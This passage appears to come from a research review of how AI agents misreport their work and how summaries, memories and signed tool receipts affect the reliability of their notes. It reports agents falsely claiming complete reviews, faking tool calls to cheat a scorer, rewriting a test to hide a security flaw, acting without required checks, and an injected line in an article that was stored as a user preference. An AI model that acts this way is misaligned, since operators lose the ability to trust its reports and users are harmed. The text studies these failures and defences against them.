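The detector's success shows that the log already contained the evidence needed to catch most of these errors when the agent wrote its report. The agent might still have missed them on rereading, since the detector is a separate call to a strong model with a checklist. The researchers also scored the detector against their own annotations, which may miss the same errors. In one disagreement, the agent claimed that a command had created a file. The log showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded, so the annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. That flag is reasonable for a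 source label, because the claim was an inference, though probably a true one.

In a much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) rechecked ten announcements of code fixes on a platform that they run for AI agents. In four cases, their check failed to confirm the fix in the file that the announcement named. They conclude that nobody should trust such claims without an independent check, but in three of those cases the code did exist elsewhere: twice in a different file and once in a file of the same name in another directory. They couldn't reproduce the remaining failure. The study is weak evidence of how often models are wrong, because the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 12% to 74% and a human author operates the account that made the announcements. It does illustrate how a source label can give the wrong location for something that exists.

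### Where false claims were rarer

Other studies found fewer false claims of completion. In *AgentSWE*, a benchmark by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), coding agents have hours to build, extend or improve other agents. Most of the results were poor, and newly built agents averaged 11 points out of 100 on cases their builders hadn't seen. But when the researchers compared the builders' final reports with the records, they found contradictions in only 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, or 15% in all.

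All nine of these reports claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. If this holds generally, readers can usually rely on notes marked "not finished" but should check those marked "finished". The evidence is thin, however. The researchers were counting false claims of completion, so it isn't surprising that all nine were false claims of completion. The lack of contradicted admissions is more informative, but admissions usually claim less, so there is less in them for a log to contradict.

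An agent's report can be consistent with its log even when the work failed. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 on the two practice cases that their builders could see, but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. If one of those builders reported success after seeing a practice score of 95, its report would match its records but be wrong about how well the agent worked. The agents that the builders had extended reported less accurately than the builders did. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced an extended agent, that agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored state contradicted.

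In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents a one-line instruction and a small repository where a shortcut would look like finished work. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 combinations of model and harness never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so twice. With only 12 runs, an agent that did this 10% of the time would still have a 28% chance of a clean record. Parikh also compared each final message with the log of commands, looking for claims that tests had passed when the agent ran none, destructive commands that it didn't mention, and edits that it barely described. Gemini CLI had one of these problems in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations had none.

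In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four agents make changes to small web applications in three steps. In 11 of the 504 steps, the agent claimed to have finished although its work failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. All 11 came from Codex CLI, in four repositories that contained a page of coding rules. Codex had followed one of those rules more strictly than the hidden tests allowed for. It told the user that all tests passed, which was true of its own tests. Dhuri calls these cases "over-claims", but a tool log would not have contradicted them, because the problem was that Codex's interpretation of the task differed from the one the hidden tests were based on.

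These results conflict less than the rates suggest, because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Task | What counted as a false report | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Review 100 to 519 files | Claim of a complete review with a file untouched | 36% of runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary development work | Any claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37% of reports |
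| Wang, Qian and colleagues | Build or improve an agent | Claim of completion that the records contradict | 15% of reports |
| Dhuri | Change a small application | Claim of completion with most hidden tests failing | 2% of steps |
| Parikh | One instruction in a small repository | Shortcut taken and reported as finished work | Never in 12 runs, for most agents |

Agents on small jobs made few false claims of completion, partly because they have less reason to stop early when the job is running one test than when it is opening 519 files. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so they made their tasks more demanding. Their 80% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

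Whether a claim is true may depend more on how many things it covers than on how long the work took. The builders in *AgentSWE* could work for hours, but they got scores along the way and had one product to describe. "I read every file" is false if the agent skipped even one. An agent with a 99.5% chance of opening each file would open all 100 files of the security audit in 61% of runs, but all 519 files of the backlog in 7%. Occasional misses like these account for some of the false claims in OverclaimBench, but not for a review that skipped 59 of 100 files.

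A note about a single restart is more like Parikh's small jobs, and a summary of a week's work is more like OverclaimBench. A note that reads "checked all the config files" deserves more suspicion than one that reads "opened this config file", even if the same agent wrote both.

### Why agents overclaim

Forgetting may explain why an agent claims a complete review after opening 215 of 221 files, especially after compaction, but it fits the wider evidence poorly. If forgetting were the main cause, false claims should be most common when agents had missed only a little. Smyth and colleagues instead found that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the lines as after reading nearly all of them. An agent that opened one proof out of 240 had very little to forget. Forgetting should also lead some agents to deny work they had done, but the *AgentSWE*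 reports contained no such errors.

Agents might instead fill in what usually happens, like the people who remembered hearing that a dropped pitcher had broken. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single defective proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without flagging the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step lacked one. Both statements fit a typical proof better than the one the model had been given. A log can't reveal this error, because the model had opened the file. The passing plugin test fits the same pattern, since a plugin that passes a test usually starts.

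The remaining explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful. As evidence that models claim actions they never took, Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the research group Transluce of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. They also report that OpenAI attributed the problem to grading systems that had rewarded attempts that looked successful during o3's training. If a grader sees only the final report, a model that reviewed a third of the material can score better by saying it reviewed everything, and training will then discourage the honest answer.

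Training could have the same effect without ever rewarding a false report. If all the practice tasks were short enough for the model to finish, its reports of completion would always be accurate, and it would never learn to distinguish finishing a task from saying that it had. Smyth and colleagues raise this possibility too, but didn't test either explanation.

The differences between models suggest that training affects how often they disclose gaps in their work. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in the same harness on the same files, but GLM disclosed 35% of its gaps and DeepSeek disclosed 15%. All three GPT-5.6 models disclosed 10% or fewer, and the more capable models in the GPT and Claude families did not disclose a larger share than the less capable ones. Training could discourage disclosure by rewarding models for looking successful. It could also have this effect without such a reward,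 because a model trained mostly on reports of finished work would tend to write "finished". The existing studies can't separate these explanations. Running the same model on the same reviews before and after reinforcement learning would help, as long as the comparison also accounted for how much each version read.

An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides stronger evidence that agents act on what they expect a scorer to see. Smyth and colleagues also cite this investigation, which covered OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, which is very different from skipping files in a review, so the case shows that agents can act on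 what they expect a scorer to see, but not that this causes ordinary overclaiming.

Asking for honest labels could help with only some of these causes. It can't restore history the agent has lost, so an agent that forgets needs a harness that shows it the log. It probably won't stop an agent from filling in what it expects, because an agent that hasn't noticed the substitution will sincerely label it "observed". Asking the agent to copy out the relevant line of the log might work better, since the agent would have to look at the log again.

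A request is most likely to work when the problem is a trained habit of sounding finished, because the agent still has the facts and the request tells it that a gap is an acceptable answer. The evidence isn't encouraging, though. OpenAI has tried to train the habit away by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work and still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, even though OverclaimBench's prompts asked every agent how it had scoped its review.

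A narrower request might work better than a general one, though none of these studies tested this. An agent asked to "list every file in this folder that you did not open" can't just skip the subject, so it has to answer honestly or falsely. A program can then compare the list with the log, provided that the agent can't alter the log, which is what signed receipts are meant to ensure.

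## What happens to labels when notes are summarised and read again

A correct label is useful only if it is still on the note when the agent reads it. Long-running agents rewrite their history many times, and any rewrite can drop an "I think" or a "not checked".

### One compaction, step by step

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, reproduce the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. When the history grows past a set length, the harness keeps the user's first message and the agent's latest step word for word. It sends everything in between to a model, which must write a "compact, factual summary" under five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers.

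The prompt requires the model to copy file paths, dates and times exactly, and not to attribute one user's statement to another. But it includes no instruction to record whether a statement came from a tool's output or from the agent's own reasoning, or how sure the agent was.

Suppose the maintenance agent hedged its claims properly this time. A summary that follows the prompt could look like this made-up one.

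| In the history | In the summary |
|---|---|
| A restart command at 14:02 that returned "success" | Decisions: restarted the service at 14:02, succeeded |
| "Errors are down, because of the restart, I think" | Decisions: restart fixed the errors |
| "The config file should still hold the old key, not checked" | Open to-dos: replace the old key in the config file |

The agent's guess about the cause now looks as certain as the restart. Its guess about the config file is now an assumption behind a to-do rather than a statement that someone could doubt. If the operators have already changed the key, an agent that carries out this to-do may overwrite the new one.

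OpenClaw's harness then checks that the summary has all five headings, keeps the identifiers and puts the user's task first among the pending requests. If the summary fails twice, the harness cancels the compaction. The summary in the table could pass, because none of these checks compares a statement with the evidence for it.

The agent continues from the summary without the two error counts, so it can't reconsider what caused the drop. It also can't tell that nobody opened the config file. Before the compaction, it could have searched its history and found no call that opened the file. Most calls are now missing from its context, so not finding one doesn't show that the file was never opened.

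At the next compaction, the harness gives the model the old summary and the new events, with instructions to remove stale or duplicate detail. A hedge kept in the old summary can still be lost in the new one.

### How much of a summary has no source

OpenClaw's prompt is fairly typical. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems that publish them, which excludes Claude Code. Of these, 18 ask for decisions, 17 ask for remaining work, and 21 ask for at least one of the two. Half of the 18 ask for decisions without the reasons behind them, so a model that follows them has little cause to keep those reasons, and even less to keep words such as "I think" that show how confident it was.

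To see what such a prompt produces, Min and Chen ran OpenClaw's compaction on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent and wrote the summaries. Three runs of each task produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. Min and Chen counted an entry as supported if a tool output or the previous summary established its content. To decide this, they used Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text.

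| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Models copied identifiers reliably, as the prompt told them to. The entries without a source were mostly about what to do next. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-dos appeared again in the following summary. But each summary, from the first to the fifth, contained about four of them because the model kept writing new ones.

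Min and Chen then traced the causes of the 44 failed runs, excluding nine whose tasks had faulty official solutions. In 29 of the remaining 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, three contradicted a tool output, and four were supported by one.

The most common problem, found in 15 runs, was that the summary changed the meaning of the user's request. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed the task as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In five other runs, the summary added an item to report that nobody had requested. One of the three contradicted entries was a payment total of $531, which didn't match the transactions the agent had retrieved.

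### What the figures can bear

The overall figure of 17.9% depends on the mix of entries, much as the accuracy of source labels does. More than half of the entries are identifiers, which are nearly always supported. Without them, the figure is about 35%.

The figure for pending requests is high mainly because of how the researchers defined a source. They didn't count the user's task as one, since the agent can still read the task after compaction. But OpenClaw's harness puts the task at the top of the pending requests in every summary, so around 667 of the 1,384 entries in that section are probably the user's own words. Without that section, the overall share falls to about 14%.

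Jev's mistakes matter more because they affect the shares that Min and Chen report. To test Jev, they had language models label 300 decisions and to-dos by a written protocol, and settled the few disagreements themselves. Jev's discrimination score against these labels was 0.905, which is good, but at the threshold they used, it recognised only 64.2% of the entries that had a source. They acknowledge that their shares of entries without a source are therefore upper bounds.

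The published percentages allow a rough correction for Jev's errors. The annotators also judged whether each entry was correct, meaning that following it would not break any of the task's checks. They could decide this for 298 entries, of which 24 were incorrect. Of the supported entries, 92.2% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the unsupported ones. Only a split of 245 supported and 53 unsupported entries fits these figures, so about 18% of the sample lacked a source, while Jev's error rates imply that it flagged about 46%. Only a little over a third of the decisions and to-dos that Jev flagged really had no source, and the true share of open to-dos without a source is probably well below 67.7%.

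These labels can also be used to answer the objection to the failure analysis that successful runs might contain just as many unsupported entries. Half of the 300 entries came from successful runs and half from failed ones, and entries without a source were correct almost as often as the others. An unsupported entry is usually a reasonable plan. In one task, all three runs contained the same unsupported entry, and one of them succeeded.

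The 29 of 35 figure is hard to interpret because nobody traced the actions in successful runs. After a compaction, an agent takes much of its direction from the summary, so most of its actions may carry out some summary entry whether they turn out well or badly. The 35 failures also came from only ten task templates, and nine of the failures came from the same template.

The 22 unsupported entries are stronger evidence, since 22 of 29 is far more than 18%. But the failure analysis accepted only tool outputs as support, while the labelled sample also accepted the previous summary. A claim that the model invented at the first compaction and repeated at the second would therefore be unsupported in the failure analysis but supported in the labelled sample. Counting the previous summary as support also explains part of why Jev's unsupported share fell from 29.2% in first summaries to 12.6% in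 third and later ones.

### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, splits each new summary into entries and searches the tool outputs for the passages most similar to each one. Jev receives all the entries and passages in one request and estimates, for each entry, the probability that it contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The harness deletes entries that score below 0.5 and keeps the rest unchanged. The method does not change the agent or the summary prompt, and it costs less than $0.002 per task.

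They tested it on AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, counting the tasks an agent solved in all three runs. They also tried using the model that wrote the summary as its own judge.

| Benchmark and model | No compaction | Ordinary summary | Filtered by the writer | Filtered by Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
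| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 76.8% |

Jev's filter raised this measure of reliability by between 2.1 percentage points (two of 95 tasks) and 8.9 percentage points (15 of 168). Average success rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the other.

The column for the writer is direct evidence on whether a model can label its own notes. When the writer filtered the entries, the result was the best of any compaction method in one setting but worse than using no filter in the other three. The writer deleted about as many entries as Jev, so it evidently deleted the wrong ones more often. It was also less consistent. When the researchers sent the same requests five times, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on 8.6% of entries and Jev on 2.1%.

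The reason Jev's filter helps is less clear. If most of the decisions and to-dos it deletes have a source, the benefit may come partly from removing instructions of any kind, so the agent goes back to the user's original request. Something like this happened when a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. With that entry removed from the summary, the agent reread the request, set meditation to "no" and succeeded every time. Min and Chen don't compare their filter with simply dropping the to-dos and pending requests, which would have tested this explanation.

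An agent that opens a note days later may not be able to reread the original request. In the experiments, however, the request always stayed in view, and compaction began at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Deletion can also remove something the agent needs. On one task, Jev deleted a correct reminder to text only the newly registered recipients, and MiniMax-M3 then failed two of its three runs.

The filter also misses the labelling error that could do the most harm. "Restart fixed the errors" should pass the filter as Jev's question is worded, because it contains information from tool outputs: there was a restart, and errors did fall. The inference that the restart caused the fall would then also be kept, still unlabelled. Min and Chen acknowledge that their method keeps wrong conclusions drawn from real observations. Marking such an entry "inferred" would give the agent more information than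 deleting it or keeping it unmarked, but they didn't test labels.

### A killed process recorded as a success

A summary can also overstate an observation that the agent did make. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Code ran a script that sent a series of queries to an online service. The first two queries seemed to succeed, and their results appeared in the terminal. Then a time limit killed the script with exit code 143 before it saved the results to its output file.

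The compaction summary recorded both queries as completed, with specific results. A new session, running on a different version of the model, treated this as established, as did the paper's author and a separate chat assistant to which the author mentioned the results. Someone eventually opened the output file and found 11 attempts, all of which had failed.

"The first query is complete" was an inference, and the exit code was evidence against it. A correct observation would have been "The terminal showed a result for the first query." The paper calls the results fabricated, which seems too strong if they did appear on the screen. It also doesn't explain how a script that stopped before saving could leave a file with 11 failed attempts, so the file may have come from another run.

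This is one case from one person's work, and the author acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows enough about Claude Code's compaction to say why it happened. The paper lists three more failures from the same two days, but they involve stale or missing information and don't show a summary changing a result. The case is still useful because a program could have caught the error. The harness received the exit code and could have attached it to anything the summary took from that command.

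### Memories of things nobody confirmed

Many assistants pass their conversations to a separate memory system, which picks out facts about the user and stores them for later sessions. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these systems on long simulated conversations in which the correct memories were known. Its memory accuracy measure is the share of stored memories that are factual, with partly correct ones counted as half. In some conversations, the assistant says something false but plausible about the user, and the user doesn't respond to it. Storing such a remark is a source error, and false memory resistance is the share of these remarks that the system leaves out.

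A system that stores such a remark records the assistant's words as a fact about the user. The table gives scores for conversations averaging about 160,000 tokens per user, then for the same conversations padded to a million tokens with unrelated material.

| Memory system | Memory accuracy | False remarks left out | Correct memories found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 61% / 46% | 57% / 88% | 43% / 3% |
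| Mem0 with graph | 62% / 41% | 56% / 88% | 43% / 2% |
| Memobase | 32% / 26% | 81% / 85% | 15% / 6% |
| MemOS | 60% / 44% | 45% / 29% | 74% / 82% |
| Supermemory | 61% / 30% | 52% / 37% | 42% / 53% |

A system can score high on resistance by storing very little. Mem0 left out 88% of the false remarks in the padded conversations, but it also missed 97% of the correct memories. MemOS found the most correct memories, but it also stored the most false remarks. None of these systems combined good coverage with good resistance.

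The accuracy scores may be too low. In the shorter conversations, Mem0's stored memories that matched a correct one averaged 86%, which implies an average of about 14% for the rest. Some of the rest were presumably invented, but the score depends on how strictly GPT-4o, the grader, treated true details that the researchers hadn't listed.

Newer systems are more accurate, but some remember little. In *TrustMem*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to update its memory, with another model checking each update for omissions, distortions and unsupported content. On the shorter conversations, its accuracy was 68% and it found 57% of the correct memories. Another system, AtomMem, reached 88% accuracy but found fewer than one in 300. They call their extraction results the best so far, but their comparison omits MemOS, which had a higher combined score in the original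 tests (80 against 69). They also don't report resistance to false remarks, so the latest figures for that here are HaluMem's from January 2026.

A memory can record the wrong source. In one example, a system called MemAgent read a list of sample commands and stored one of them, "add new email to contacts", as something the user had done on 10 January 2024.

A memory system can also attribute a web page's text to the user. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, had five models summarise a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line in every trial as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings, while Claude Haiku 5.5 never did. In later conversations, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's lacked critical information, compared with 21% and 7% after the same article without the line. Asked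 where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning" and left out the danger of carbon monoxide. The label "reported" would not have prevented this, because it doesn't identify who reported the preference.

### Notes that widen what someone said

A note can attribute a statement to the right person but change its meaning. For example, an operator might tell the maintenance agent "go ahead, no need to check with me" before one restart. The agent then writes "the operator doesn't want to be asked before restarts" and labels it "reported". But the operator was talking about only one restart, and the agent inferred the general rule.

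In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' notes overgeneralise what a user said. They gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated file, and had a simulated user object when the agent asked for confirmation. Each agent then wrote a note for later sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Raters judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale of scope.

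The raters were language models, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. For example, "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably apply to more than the current task. But requests to hurry, which are clearer in scope, had a similar result. When users asked for speed on one task, only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

The wider notes changed what the agents did. Liang and colleagues loaded them into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of trials. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the task type, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

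Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. If a note omits the situation it came from, an agent that follows it exactly will apply it everywhere. If a share *q* of later tasks falls outside that situation, and acting without a check is harmful there, the agent's rate of harmful actions rises from zero to *q*. An agent can also apply a note too broadly even when it states its limits correctly. To separate the two problems, the researchers gave some agents the original conversation instead of a note, so that nothing was missing. These agents still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of trials, so better notes would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The ratings of scope also didn't consistently predict which notes led to unsafe actions, so reading an agent's notes is not a sufficient check.

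Procedures became too general in the same way. Agents repaired outdated tests for correct code and wrote notes on how they had done it. They then faced a correct test for code that had a security flaw. With its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the flaw in 82% of trials, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with the original conversations. Here the notes caused almost all of the increase. They kept the method, "update the test", but left out the reason it had been right, which was that the test was out of date.

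Cahyono also found that passing remarks about a person become broader claims in notes. During an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, a simulated user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Four of the five models recorded this in at least 99% of their notes, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 78%. GPT-6 Luna wrote "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", which presents a single remark as a permanent trait.

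Four of the five models left out critical information more often in later answers on other topics, by 5 to 14 percentage points. But part of this increase came from having any earlier chat. Compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 points. The evidence that models store such remarks as traits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these traits harm later answers.

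Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to expose harmful effects, so their rates don't show how often an agent would cause damage in ordinary use. Notes also barely affected their strongest model, Claude Fable 5, on a separate test of cheating, raising its rate from 18% to 19%. They raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 29% to 74% on the same test, so stronger models aren't reliably safer.

### Why benchmark scores can hide the loss

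Agents that rely on summaries often don't do badly, despite these losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of shortening an agent's history (compaction) on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. No method did better than having the model summarise its own work in the usual way. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't help either. How early compaction began also made little difference for the two models with the largest context windows.

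The researchers think this is because these tasks leave most of the important information on disk, so an agent that forgets what it wrote can open the file again. The goal also never changes. They ran only a few tasks from each benchmark, twice per setting, so they could have missed small differences between the methods. None of the methods checked the sources of summary entries, so the result doesn't contradict Min and Chen's. On AppWorld, where compaction began far earlier and the agent worked through simulated apps, ordinary summaries did make both models less reliable.

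Information that exists only in the conversation was lost much more often. The task of rebuilding a program had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In logs of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

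The label "not checked" is more like one of those rules than like a file, because it qualifies a statement, isn't needed to describe the work, and the agent can't recover it from the code. Salle and colleagues didn't measure hedges or source labels, but if models treat them as they treat the rules, losing them would hardly change benchmark scores.

A lost qualifier is also hard to detect from the entries that remain. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined compaction failures in two open models and attributed about 90% of them to omissions from the summary. The rest involved invented or altered content, sometimes together with an omission. In one of those cases, an agent had to remove a function's calls from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove them everywhere, and the code broke.

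Their system looks for omissions by letting the agent continue with its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did in the meantime, and has the summary corrected if it lacks something the agent relied on. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the agent took only two to four steps on average while the summary was being written. If it didn't need the config file during those steps, the comparison would give the judge no sign that the summary had dropped "not checked".

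## What a record made by the harness proves

Even when a summary omits the words "not checked", the harness still has a log of the files the agent opened. The harness runs the tool calls itself, so it can record where a result came from without relying on the model. That makes its record a better basis for a source label than the model's own account, though the record proves less than it may seem to.

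### Recording a call without asking the model

When the maintenance agent asks for a restart, the harness runs the tool and logs the call. It can also give the log entry an identifier and return it with the output, so that the model can copy the identifier into a note. The model chooses which call to make and what to write about it later, but it has no part in writing the log entry. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that logs tool calls this way for scientific work. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software then captures the inputs and outputs every time the tool runs.

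Their records use a standard vocabulary for provenance, the history of how something came about. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, divides this history into entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and can use or generate entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. In *PROV-DM*, the restart would be an activity that used a command and generated the output "success", with the maintenance agent responsible for it. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) stores tool calls this way, with the arguments as entities used and the results as entities generated.

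The vocabulary also has a term for one entity being derived from another, but a log of inputs and outputs doesn't establish derivation. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, an agent might open the config file and then write its claim about the key from memory, and the log would show only that the agent had opened the file.

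### A receipt, field by field

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that checks an agent's answers against signed receipts before the user sees the answers. In the paper's main example, a user asks for messages from Alice and the agent searches the user's email. The receipt for that search has nine fields.

| Field | Content in the example | Covered by the printed signature formula |
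|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this call | Yes |
| Tool name | Email search | Yes |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the search request | Yes |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the full output | Yes |
| Result count | 3 | No |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | No |
| Timestamp | When the call ran | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |
| Signature | A code computed from the covered fields and a secret key | – |

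A hash is a short string computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash. Anyone who kept the full output can use the hash to confirm that it is the original, but nobody can recover the output from the hash. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves the count out. If the software follows the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count of 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. The output hash gives some indirect protection, because anyone who kept the full output could count the results again. Still, NabaOS compares claims with the count and the facts, so the signature should cover both.

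The same secret key both makes and checks these signatures, so an outside auditor who could check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) avoids this by signing with a private key and giving auditors a public key that can only check signatures. Maxwell's software runs as a separate program between the agent and its tools, and records whether each call succeeded, returned an error, crashed partway or never ran because the request was invalid. If the log recorded only requests, an agent could cite a failed restart as evidence that it had restarted the service.

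NabaOS works in six stages. After the user makes a request, the harness runs the search and creates the receipt. The harness then gives the model the user's request, the search output and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to tag every factual claim with its source. The model writes its answer, followed by the tags and the identifier of the receipt behind each claim. A program checks the claims against the receipts, and the user sees the answer with a trust level such as "Fully Verified" or "Ungrounded".

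The tags come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

| Tag | Basu's example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Alice sent three emails | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts match |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The premises exist, so there are emails from Alice |
| Testimony | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | The agent fetched a page from Reuters |
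| Absence | No emails matched the search | The search returned zero results |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no tool evidence | Nothing, and the program flags the claim |

A sixth tag covers comparisons. The tags for observation, inference and testimony match the source labels "observed", "inferred" and "reported", and "ungrounded" is close to "assumed". The tag for absence would be a useful addition to an agent's notes, because "no errors found" can mean either that a search returned nothing or that the agent never searched. There is a receipt only if the agent searched.

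The checks on inference and testimony can confirm that a source exists or was fetched, but not that it supports the note. The existence of Alice's emails doesn't show that she is worried, and fetching a Reuters page doesn't show that it contains the forecast.

### What the detection rates measure

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each of six types. For comparison, Basu tested a simple classifier that looks for signs of fabrication in the response without using receipts.

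| Planted error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% |
| False absence | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% |

Receipts help least with the most dangerous labelling error, an inference labelled "observed". Their advantage was about 30 percentage points for invented calls and false absences, where the log directly contradicts the claim, but only 10 points for inferences presented as fact. No receipt contradicts "Alice is worried about the deadline", so the program relies partly on the model to tag the claim as an inference. If the model tags it as an observation, the program can only roughly compare it with the receipt's facts. Basu acknowledges that a systematically dishonest model could tag every claim as tool output.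 An honest model would cause the same problem if it mistook its conclusion for something it had read.

The 82.3% also doesn't show how often models tag their own inferences correctly. Basu planted the errors by editing correct responses, and doesn't say who tagged the edited text. Basu does report that, when asked for tags, Claude supplied them about 92% of the time, GPT-4 about 88% and open models about 85%. But those figures measure whether models supplied tags, not whether the tags were correct, so a model that tagged every claim as an observation would score 100%.

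Basu attributes the low rate for invented sources to failed attempts to reopen the cited pages. Reopening a page shows whether it exists, but an agent can cite a real page that it never read. When every web request goes through the harness, the log shows whether the agent fetched the page. Reopening pages is mainly useful for agents that browse outside the harness.

The detection rates are best treated as approximate, because some details in the results are unexplained. With 200 errors of each type, every rate from a single run should be a multiple of 0.5%, but none is. The rates may be averages over several runs that the paper doesn't describe. The six rates average 87%, but Basu reports 91% overall, and the two figures should match because there are equal numbers of each type. Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should also expose every invented call that cites one, so it is unclear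 why NabaOS missed 5.8% of them.

NabaOS also flagged 4% of the correct responses. This hardly matters in a benchmark where two thirds of the responses contain an error. But if only 5% of an agent's real responses contained an error, about 46% of the warnings would be false alarms, even with a detection rate of 91%.

Maxwell tested a similar check on replies that two fairly small models wrote after real tool calls, some of which Maxwell had deliberately caused to fail. Of the 60 replies, 26 made a claim that the receipts didn't support. The software flagged 25 of these, but it also wrongly flagged 13 of the other 34. The test was small and was run by the tool's developer. Because some failures were deliberate, 26 in 60 is not an ordinary error rate. Still, the results suggest that matching free text to receipts is harder than Basu's 4% implies.

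### The maintenance agent's three claims

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes three verdicts for a claim checked against records: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose the maintenance agent has labelled all three claims in its note "observed".

To check the label on the note "the restart succeeded at 14:02", a program finds the restart call in the log and verifies its signature. The log supports the label because the time and the word "success" match the note.

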